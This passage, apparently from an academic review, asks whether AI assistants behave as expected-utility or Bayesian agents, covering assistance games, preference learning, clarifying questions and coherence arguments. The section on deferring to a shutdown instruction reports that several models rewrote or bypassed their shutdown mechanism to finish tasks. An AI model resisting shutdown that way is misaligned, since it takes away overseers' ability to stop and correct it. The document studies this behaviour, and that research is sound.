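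Chess provides the clearest evidence against a tidy division. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves involved sacrificing material, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

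The researchers traced much of this to a preference for safe play in the later layers. When they steered the network to give less importance to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of these puzzles. On 10,000 more varied puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The original training objective did not cause the errors, since the search that generates the network's training targets would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight on the correct move in the puzzles that the network got wrong.

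This preference for safety is difficult to classify as either a belief or a goal. The network has a value head that predicts the result of the game, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This is evidence against a belief that sacrifices usually fail, although the value head had an easier task because it saw the board one move later. The preference also does not look like a goal that competes with winning, because the network learned it from games that the engine was playing to win. Sandmann and colleagues interpret it as a habit that is sensible in most positions and carries over to the few where it is wrong.

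A travel assistant could fail in the same way. Its middle layers might compute that the Frankfurt ticket is better for the user, while its last layers still favour direct flights because they were the safe recommendation in training. Correcting its timetable or its estimate of what the user wants would not help. Under the assistance definition, booking a direct flight would be misaligned, since it does not maximize the user's expected utility given the assistant's beliefs. But an evaluator who examined only the middle layers would find accurate beliefs and the right goal, and would pass the assistant.

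## Whether assistants act as Bayesian agents uncertain about the user

An assistant aligned under the assistance definition would treat the user's utility function as one of the things it is uncertain about. It would update its beliefs about what the user wants from what the user says and chooses, and act on those beliefs for the user's benefit. Researchers can test whether assistants behave this way without first finding a utility function in the network.

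### Assistance games and the off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this agent a formal setting, the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set out a general version in *AssistanceZero*. The game begins by drawing θ, a description of what the person wants, from a known distribution. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step t both of them act, and both receive the same reward R, which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and θ. Given a model of how the person behaves, the best assistant maximizes

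E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

where γ discounts later rewards. The assistant's reward depends on what the person wants and not on whether she approves, so it gains nothing by fooling her about the result. Her actions also depend on θ, so the assistant can learn from watching her and from asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argued that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate the argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Let u be the plan's utility for her, with doing nothing and being switched off both worth 0. A rational person allows the plan only when u is positive, so deferring to her is worth

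E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The right-hand side is the better of acting and doing nothing, so deferring is never worse than either.

Human error weakens the argument. Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, stopping it is worth 0, and the person decides wrongly with probability e. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e, so deferring beats acting only if e < 1 − p. A robot that is 73 per cent sure its plan is good should defer to anyone who errs less than 27 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent the limit falls to 5 per cent, and a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who makes mistakes.

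Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person is only boundedly rational, a robot stays under her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her utility. They also find a problem with how companies collect preference data. Raters usually have to pick one of two replies, and when they cannot rank the two, they may choose differently the next time. A robot that learns from such choices will underestimate the rater's rationality and have less reason to defer to her.

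### Updating, asking and deferring in one example

The model predicts that an assistant will update by Bayes' rule, ask when an answer is worth its cost, and defer when it is uncertain. Suppose the travel assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the user cares most about price. She then picks the cheapest flight on a list, which she would do with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The new probability is

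(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

If a correct guess about her priority is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 and gets a truthful answer, then acting is worth 0.73 and asking is worth 0.9. The table continues the example for a user who keeps choosing the cheapest flight.

| Cheapest flight chosen | Belief, and value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
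| Never yet | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Once | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Three times | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The assistant should ask until it has seen the third choice, and then stop. An assistant that always asks or never asks does not match this prediction.

### Learning preferences from choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested updating with a task much like this one. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one she chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. For each feature, the user may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model picked the user's favourite flight in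 100 new sets.

They compared the models with a Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts with all 624 users equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Its accuracy rose from 58 per cent after one round to 81 per cent after five. The eight language models finished between 37 and 58 per cent (random guessing gives 33 per cent), and most improved little after the first round. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45 to 58 per cent. Human volunteers, who saw only 48 of the users, rose from 39 to 47 per cent.

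Low accuracy does not by itself show that a model fails to update. Many of the 624 users prefer long or expensive flights, so a model that expected people to want cheap ones would do badly at first even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often default to assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. But enough evidence should overcome even a strong prior. If the travel assistant began 99 per cent sure that the user cared most about price, and she then passed over the cheapest flight five times, its belief should fall to about 16 per cent. Qiu and colleagues extended the conversations to 30 rounds and found no meaningful improvement, so a bad prior is unlikely to be the main problem. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much either.

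Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned three models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted, and separately on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
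|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, mistakes included, than from the right answers. In the first round, nothing the model has seen determines the right answer, so training on it partly rewards lucky guesses. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendation follows from the evidence in the conversation, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

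### Actions, choice policies and beliefs

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without having beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for those beliefs in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, concentrating on Gemma. They separated the flight a model recommends from its choice policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to all three flights, and from its beliefs about the user's preferences. For a Bayesian agent the beliefs P(θ) determine the expected utility of a flight o,

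EU(o) = Σ P(θ) × (o · θ), summed over possible users θ,

and the policy gives more probability to flights with higher expected utility. Here o · θ multiplies each feature of the flight by the user's preference for it and adds up the results.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| When wrong, probability on the Bayesian second choice | 52% | 48% |
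| When wrong, probability on the Bayesian last choice | 17% | 26% |
| Correct response to an edited belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement when a program chooses from the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The second and third rows show that the Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were more sensible. Bayes' rule requires that the order of the evidence not matter, and shuffling it did not significantly change either trained model's accuracy.

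To edit the model's belief, they averaged activations from conversations that pointed to a clear preference, such as for low prices. They blended this average into the activations of new conversations and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when a Bayesian's would. In the Bayesian-trained model it usually did, whereas random edits had almost no effect. The edit had to cover 33 positions in the text and eight layers. Changing a single position and layer did nothing, so the model's belief seems to be spread across the conversation.

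The last row comes from reading the model's beliefs with probes and passing them to a program that calculates expected utility. For the Bayesian-trained model, this improved agreement by only 2 points over the model's own choices, so the model already turns its beliefs into recommendations about as well as the program does. The model trained on correct answers gained 9 points, which suggests that it did not fully use the information it had about the user.

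These experiments come closer than any test of behaviour alone to finding the kind of agent the assistance definition describes. But the flight task is a weak test of uncertainty. Because utility is a weighted sum of features, a flight's expected utility depends only on the average of the assistant's beliefs about the user's preferences. An assistant that is sure the user cares moderately about price should therefore make the same recommendation as one that thinks "not at all" and "a great deal" equally likely, though the second should be readier to ask the user.

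Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a model to do both. Their teacher was a Bayesian program that asks whichever question has the highest expected information gain,

EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − E[ H[p(y | θ, a)] ],

where a is the question, y is the answer and H measures uncertainty. The gain is high when the program cannot predict the answer but would be able to if it knew θ. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate the teacher's questions and, in one version, to write down the teacher's beliefs before acting. In a film task it asked a simulated user to compare pairs of films she had seen, and then recommended one of 40 she had not. On a scale where 0 is her favourite and 1 her least favourite, the average rank of its recommendation went from 0.50 to 0.10, against 0.07 for the teacher. The model also learned to work out hidden circuits, a task on which it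 had previously failed every time. Writing down the beliefs mattered most where the final decision required inference beyond the answers themselves.

The skill did not transfer to an unseen type of task. Qiu and colleagues report that training on flights improved recommendations for hotels and online shopping, but those tasks also involve inferring tastes from choices. Both results fit a model that has learned Bayesian inference for a family of problems, and neither supports treating Bayesian inference as a general trait of the model.

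### The martingale test

A Bayesian's predictions should not change, on average, when it merely imagines more data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this requirement into a test of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. After n observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

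p(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n) for every k.

This is the martingale property. It holds for any Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Before the travel assistant has seen any choices, it should assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 to the user picking the cheapest flight. If it imagines that she picks it, its prediction for her second choice rises to 0.66, and if it imagines that she doesn't, the prediction falls to 0.41. The average of these predictions, weighted by the probability of each case, should equal the original prediction, and it does: 0.55 × 0.66 + 0.45 × 0.41 ≈ 0.55. An assistant whose second predictions were 0.7 and 0.5 would average 0.61, so it would have become more confident that she is thrifty without learning anything about her.

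Falck and colleagues looked for such drift in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic problems. They found none when the models generated short sequences of imagined data, but they did find it in some settings when the sequences were longer. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. The researchers conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

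That conclusion is too strong if it rules out approximate Bayesian inference. The review *Everything Is Prediction* explains why one might expect language models to approximate it. If training text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, the best prediction of the next word weights each source by its probability given the text so far, as Bayes' rule prescribes. But it also reports that real models only partially pass the martingale and exchangeability tests, and that the order of examples affects their predictions. The 2024 experiments also used old models.

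Real conversations are harder to test because the order of a user's choices often matters. Someone who books cheap flights until she is promoted and expensive ones afterwards has given different evidence from someone who did the reverse. Even then, passing would show only that a model predicts like a Bayesian, since it could predict a user's choices perfectly without trying to get her what she would choose.

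### Judgements made on a person's behalf

An assistant that maximizes a user's expected utility needs consistent estimates of what things are worth to her. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked for estimates in dollars. These are judgements about the person, unlike the choices that researchers use to fit a model's own utilities. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make her indifferent between the offers.

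If a single utility function U lies behind the answers, the two types must agree. For items x and y at prices p and q, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose the assistant says that the user would pay $500 for a direct flight that costs $450, and $420 for the Frankfurt ticket, which costs $300. The direct flight would leave her $50 better off and the Frankfurt ticket $120, so the Frankfurt price could rise by $70 before she became indifferent. If the assistant is asked how much that price could rise and answers "$20", it has contradicted itself. If it answers that the price would have to fall, it is implying that she prefers the direct flight, though its earlier figures favor the Frankfurt ticket.

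The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared averages, so that random variation between answers would not count as inconsistency. They tested flights, apartments and hotels with three descriptions of preferences each, which gave nine groups of questions per model. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B were inconsistent in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B in four. For particular pairs of offers, the two types of question gave results that differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, they clearly favoured different offers.

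The size of the errors matters more than the number of rejections. The best-fitting utility function differed from the average answers by 2 to 5 per cent of the price for flights, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. One utility function would therefore be an adequate summary for many flight bookings, but for hotels it could easily rank the wrong room first. The hotel questions had a different structure, however, so the two domains are not strictly comparable.

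A coherent but uncertain assistant might also fail this test, depending on how it turns its uncertainty into a single number. Imagine three equally likely kinds of user, who value the direct flight at $300, $400 and $500, and the Frankfurt ticket at $350, $250 and $300 respectively. The median values are $400 and $300, a difference of $100. But the differences for the three users are −$50, $150 and $200, with a median of $150. An assistant that reported averages would give $100 both ways, while one that reported medians would look inconsistent. People's stated valuations also depend on how they are asked, and an assistant that accurately predicted a person's answers would reproduce that inconsistency. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their results rule out treating models' dollar estimates as readings of one stable utility function, but they do not rule out every kind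 of Bayesian belief about the user.

### Clarifying questions

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions because it optimises for single replies that raters like. In the example above, a rater might compare a reply that books a flight with one that asks what matters most. The booking satisfies 73 per cent of users immediately, but the benefit that makes asking worth 0.9 comes in the next turn, which the rater never sees. Unless she gives the question credit for that benefit, training will favour guessing.

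Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that calculates the benefit explicitly. Their method, REVOIR, wraps a procedure around an existing language model:

1. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's answer to each, and updates the probabilities.
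3. It estimates how good its best action would be after each answer, and subtracts the cost of asking and answering.
4. It asks if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

The last step differs from maximizing information gain. Asking about the user's favourite airline might resolve a lot of uncertainty, but the answer is useless if only one airline flies to Oslo.

REVOIR also accounts for users' ability to correct mistakes. In the flight example, if a correction reduces utility by no more than a question does, acting at a belief of 0.73 is worth at least 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.9 ≈ 0.97, so the assistant should act and let the user object. If undoing a booking reduces utility by 0.4, acting is worth only 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.89, and the assistant should ask first.

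On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary prompting when both used GPT-5.4-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. A version that maximized information gain was almost as accurate but asked more questions. In a second test, an agent planned meals for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other people's preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new people's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. Deciding when to ask can't explain all of that gain, and some of it presumably comes from the examples and from keeping an explicit list of hypotheses.

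The baselines are more informative about ordinary assistants. Models that simply alternated between reasoning and acting asked very few questions and gave worse answers as a result. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at reasoning settings above "low", and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Accuracy did not improve consistently with the extra reasoning, which makes it harder to defend the lack of questions as a rational result of the model becoming surer of what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the additional effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request.

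A model might also act as if asking questions carried a large penalty. At a belief of 0.73, acting immediately makes sense if a question lowers utility by more than 0.27. An agent with any fixed penalty should still ask fewer questions when users can correct it, since corrections make acting more attractive. In a test with the small Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR did so, and the other methods asked more. This suggests irrationality but doesn't prove it, because conversations last longer when users can object, which creates more occasions to ask. All the users were also simulated, although human checkers agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

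### Deferring to a shutdown instruction

There is less evidence about deferring. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model working through a series of tasks is warned that starting the next one will shut it down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it came from the user.

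In an assistance game, a shutdown instruction is evidence that the person wants the assistant to stop. Bypassing it makes sense only if the agent is very confident that finishing is valuable and thinks the instruction is probably a mistake. A model could have reached that conclusion here, since it was also told to complete the tasks, but a trained habit of finishing tasks would produce the same behaviour. The effect of the system prompt is hard to explain on either account.

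An agent that always complies may not fit the expected-utility model anyway. Benavoli and colleagues argue that if an assistant adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. They propose giving the instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring it. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom, and no ordinary utility function can represent them. A designer who wants guaranteed deference would then have to give up the form of the utility-match definition that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports.

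### Systems built to solve assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a system to help a user whose goals it is uncertain about, rather than only describing a chatbot in those terms. They used a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person has a plan for a house and the assistant doesn't know which of more than 10^400 possible plans it is. Both players receive 1 point for each correct step, such as placing the right block, and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

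PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from acting on it. Its network has four outputs: a policy, a value estimate, a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. During training, a tree search like AlphaZero's uses these outputs to choose actions, and the policy learns to match the search.

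When paired with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3 per cent and saved almost no work. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

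This system has most of the parts the definition requires. Its designers know the reward function and the distribution of goals, and they can read the assistant's beliefs about the house from a labelled output. But those beliefs may not determine its actions. Switching off the search after training did not reduce its performance, so the policy can help without the explicit planning that uses them. To find out what the policy uses, an evaluator would have to edit the relevant activations, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did.

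The system also depends on a model of how people act. This model of the planner has to be assumed, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight human models. Those that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players badly, and the most useful ones combined imitation of people with planning. An assistant trained with a poor human model could update its beliefs flawlessly and still draw the wrong conclusions about its user.

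Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task from a large collection, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then benefit from asking questions early. Training would also reward it for pleasing the judge, so the scheme removes the incentive to fool users only to the extent that the judge is harder to fool than users are.

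### Which predictions current assistants meet

Off-the-shelf language models fit the prediction about updating only weakly. They learn something from a user's choices, but much less than the evidence allows, and their estimates of what the user values are not fully consistent with one another. The flight and martingale experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the test of dollar estimates included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose answers were also inconsistent. Models fit the prediction about asking less well, because generic reasoning models ask too little and show no sign of weighing whether an answer is worth the trouble of asking for it. The shutdown results show that some models do not reliably defer, but they don't show why.

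Training or added components can change this. A fine-tuned model can hold beliefs about a user and act on them within one family of tasks, and REVOIR can make a model ask questions at sensible times. With REVOIR, the Bayesian agent is the whole system, because the rule that compares asking with acting is outside the model's weights. An evaluator could apply the assistance definition to that system using the probabilities it writes down, but would need to test the same model separately if it were deployed without REVOIR.

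## Whether training pushes networks towards expected-utility maximization

Someone who favours utility-based definitions of alignment can accept that today's assistants choose inconsistently and still expect more capable ones to be consistent. The usual argument has two premises:

1. An agent that does not choose as some expected-utility maximizer would is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
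2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.

If this argument is sound, sufficiently capable agents will make the same choices as expected-utility maximizers. The utility-match definition would then apply to future networks, even though it doesn't fit current ones.

### A money pump

The travel assistant whose preferences formed a cycle is easy to exploit. Suppose it holds the direct ticket and would pay at least $5 to switch to any flight it prefers. A reseller can charge it $5 to switch to the Frankfurt ticket, $5 more to switch to the Thursday ticket, and $5 more to switch back to the direct ticket. The assistant then has the ticket it started with and $15 less, and it would lose $300 over twenty rounds.

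Let P(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to swap x for y, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. Suppose no round trip of swaps has a positive total price. Then whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are positive, P(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise swapping x for y, y for z, and z for x would cost the agent money. This result rules out only cycles, and it assumes that the agent has a price for every swap.

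### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem link expected-utility maximization to axioms, and neither theorem is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected-utility maximization, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

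Part of the dispute that followed was about wording, since informal summaries of theorems often leave out some of their assumptions. Both sides accepted that the argument needs completeness as an extra premise.

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something, because a lack of preference can be either indifference or a preferential gap. Suppose an assistant has no preference between a direct flight and a Thursday flight. If it is indifferent, adding a $5 meal voucher to the Thursday flight should make it prefer Thursday. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the direct flight would need the same utility as the Thursday flight both with and without the voucher, but the assistant prefers having the voucher.

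Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that if we assume completeness, we can explain the same choices as a failure of transitivity. The assistant would then be indifferent between the direct flight and each Thursday option, but not between the two Thursday options. Either way, it has no utility function. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. A network that learned its preferences from human text could well have picked some up.

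### Avoiding the pump with incomplete preferences

An agent with preference gaps can also be money-pumped. Suppose the assistant holds the Thursday flight with the voucher. A reseller offers to swap it for the direct flight, and then to swap the direct flight for the Thursday flight without the voucher. The assistant has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and lose the voucher for nothing.

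The assistant can avoid losing in this pump, unlike in the cycle. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. With this rule, once it has given up the Thursday flight with the voucher, it refuses the Thursday flight without one and keeps the direct flight.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose it gives up X and later has to choose between Y and Z. It would have given up X only if at least one of them was not worse than X. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding Y as worse than X and leaving Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would not have given up X.

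A reseller could also offer the trades in the opposite order, first swapping the Thursday flight for the direct flight, then the direct flight for the Thursday flight with the voucher. An assistant that accepted only strict improvements would refuse the first swap and miss the voucher. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, excludes any sequence of trades if the agent prefers the result of another available sequence, and lets the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest.

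An assistant that chooses by history has to remember what it gave up, but a language model often starts each conversation with no memory of the last. A reseller who made the two offers in separate conversations could still take the voucher. A commenter on Thornley's proposal also objected that each arbitrary choice commits the agent to a new preference, so its preferences gradually become complete anyway. Thornley accepts this but replies that the process could take a very long time, or never finish, because the agent would first have to face a wide enough range of options.

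An agent that follows the rule may be indistinguishable from a utility maximizer over any single series of trades. The difference appears only when we compare its choices across different histories. For example, the assistant may choose the plain Thursday flight over the direct flight when those are its only options, but it never chooses the plain Thursday flight over the direct one after giving up the voucher.

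Fitted utilities could easily miss such a gap. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used could, for example, assign mean utilities of 0 to the Thursday flight, 1 to the Thursday flight with the voucher and 0.5 to the direct flight, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 25. It would then predict that the assistant picks the Thursday flight with the voucher over the one without it 99 per cent of the time, but picks the direct flight over the Thursday flight 54 per cent of the time without the voucher and 46 per cent with it. An evaluator would conclude that the assistant's valuation of the direct flight was very noisy, when in fact the assistant had no valuation of it that could be compared with the others.

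### Agents as committees

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximizers. For example, an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. He argues that such committees can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. His main real-world example is financial markets. Traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off, so the deals they accept depend on how wealth came to be distributed among them. Selection pressure may remove wasteful behavior, but there is no reason for it to remove this kind of dependence on history.

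If an assistant is a committee, applying the utility-match definition means comparing several utility functions with the user's. One member's utility function might match hers perfectly while another member blocks half the bookings she wants.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), he and a colleague argue that the committee members would do better by making a contract. In their example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that 40 out of 100 such committees have mushroom and could trade it for anchovy, and 20 have anchovy and could trade it for pepperoni. If every David gives up his veto and half the Johns give up theirs, 20 committees make each trade.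 The number with anchovy stays the same, while 20 fewer have mushroom and 20 more have pepperoni. The contract completes the preferences of some committees at random, and every member gains on average.

The post adds that the agent does not have to make this contract itself. A designer could build in the completed preferences, or gradient descent could find them.

Thornley replied in the comments that the argument assumes members who veto one trade at a time without looking ahead. An agent that foresees the later trades and follows the Caprice Rule already moves from mushroom to pepperoni. An agent that doesn't foresee them won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

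Wentworth answered that a real agent may look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Suppose that if the assistant gives up the plain Thursday flight for the direct one, it has a 50% chance of being offered the voucher option later. If the offer comes, the assistant ends up better off. If not, it has the direct flight, which is no worse in its view. Another commenter argued that keeping the Thursday flight is therefore a dominated strategy. Thornley denies this, because "no worse" here only means that the agent can't rank the two, and treating that as good enough leads to a cycle. Let A and B be options separated by a gap, with + for a slightly improved version and − for a slightly worse one. Then B would beat an even gamble between B− and A+, that gamble would beat A, A would beat an even gamble between A− and B+, and that gamble would beat B.

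Thornley concedes that a far-sighted training process could make a short-sighted agent's preferences complete. Whether this helps depends on which money pumps are common. Suppose that the agent loses by choosing A in half of them and by choosing B in the other half. An agent that chooses A with probability p then loses with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so settling on one option doesn't help. If choosing A loses in 60 per cent of the pumps and choosing B loses in the rest, always choosing B lowers the chance of loss only to 40 per cent.

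### What gradient descent penalizes

An agent is exploited when it loses by its own standards, whereas training penalizes whatever lowers the trainers' score. In pretraining, the network has to predict text by people who disagree with one another and contradict themselves, and it would do this worse if it attributed a single consistent set of preferences to all of them.

Reinforcement learning can penalize a preference cycle only if the cycle lowers reward during training. When trainers score each reply separately, the three choices that make up a cycle may occur in unrelated conversations, so that no score depends on all three. Even in an environment with long tasks, money pumps may be too rare to affect training much. If one episode in 1,000 contains a pump and being exploited by it lowers the reward by 0.1, avoiding every pump raises the average reward by 0.0001. Completing one more ordinary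 task in 100, at a reward of 1 each, raises it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. The network could also learn a narrow fix, such as never buying back a ticket it has just sold, and keep the preferences that made the pump possible.

Training can push beliefs towards coherence more directly. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 both to the Frankfurt connection holding and to it failing, and training penalizes the squared error of each forecast. The total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the connection holds. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.50 in either case. Training on outcomes therefore favours coherent probabilities even if nobody intends it to.

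There is some evidence that training pushes networks towards expected-utility maximization. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews tests of language models' rationality, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting questions made a model's forecasts harder to exploit, although the training did not target consistency. However, Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies in the forecasts of models that used extended reasoning. Preferences can't be checked against outcomes as forecasts can, so these results don't show that training also makes preferences coherent.

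Everyday trade-offs are a better argument than money pumps for the claim that training pushes networks towards expected-utility maximization. An assistant might pay $200 to save an hour on one trip and refuse to pay $50 to save an hour on another. Reversing those choices would save the user the same hour for $150 less. This loss doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent through repeated trades, and an agent that manages money and time over a long project will face many such choices. If the reward depends on both, training will push the agent towards a consistent exchange rate between them. Researchers have found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models, which is compatible with this pressure but could also be explained by better knowledge of how people rank outcomes.

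Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argues, against Rohin Shah's scepticism, that coherence arguments show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. That pressure may still be too weak to turn a network into a full expected-utility maximizer. In training, it acts on resources that the trainers score and that the agent has to trade off against one another. It does little to fill gaps in the agent's preferences between outcomes that training never makes it compare.

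### Reflection and self-modification

A capable agent might notice its own inconsistencies and remove them. In 2023, people debated online whether this would lead to "strong coherence", in which a system chooses whatever maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. The restriction to states makes this a substantive claim, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function over whole histories.

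Sceptics pointed out that evolution did not give people or other animals strong coherence. Human and animal values depend on context, and shard theory predicts the same for trained networks. An agent with such values should refuse a pill that would turn it into an expected-utility maximizer, because the pill would destroy most of what it currently values.

One defender replied by asking about smaller pills, such as one a sceptic had said he would gladly take to weaken a desire that interfered with his considered aims. A long series of such edits might make an agent much more coherent, even if it would never choose to make the whole change at once. This seems plausible, but removing conflicts between values does not require putting them all on one scale. For example, a person can stop sabotaging her own plans and still have no fixed rate at which she would trade her career against her friendships.

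Preferential gaps may be less stable than other values when an agent reflects on them. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist reversing that preference, because it would then make choices it now dislikes. If it instead has a gap between x and y, acquiring a preference for x leads only to choices it already finds acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal, which uses gaps to make agents safe to shut down.

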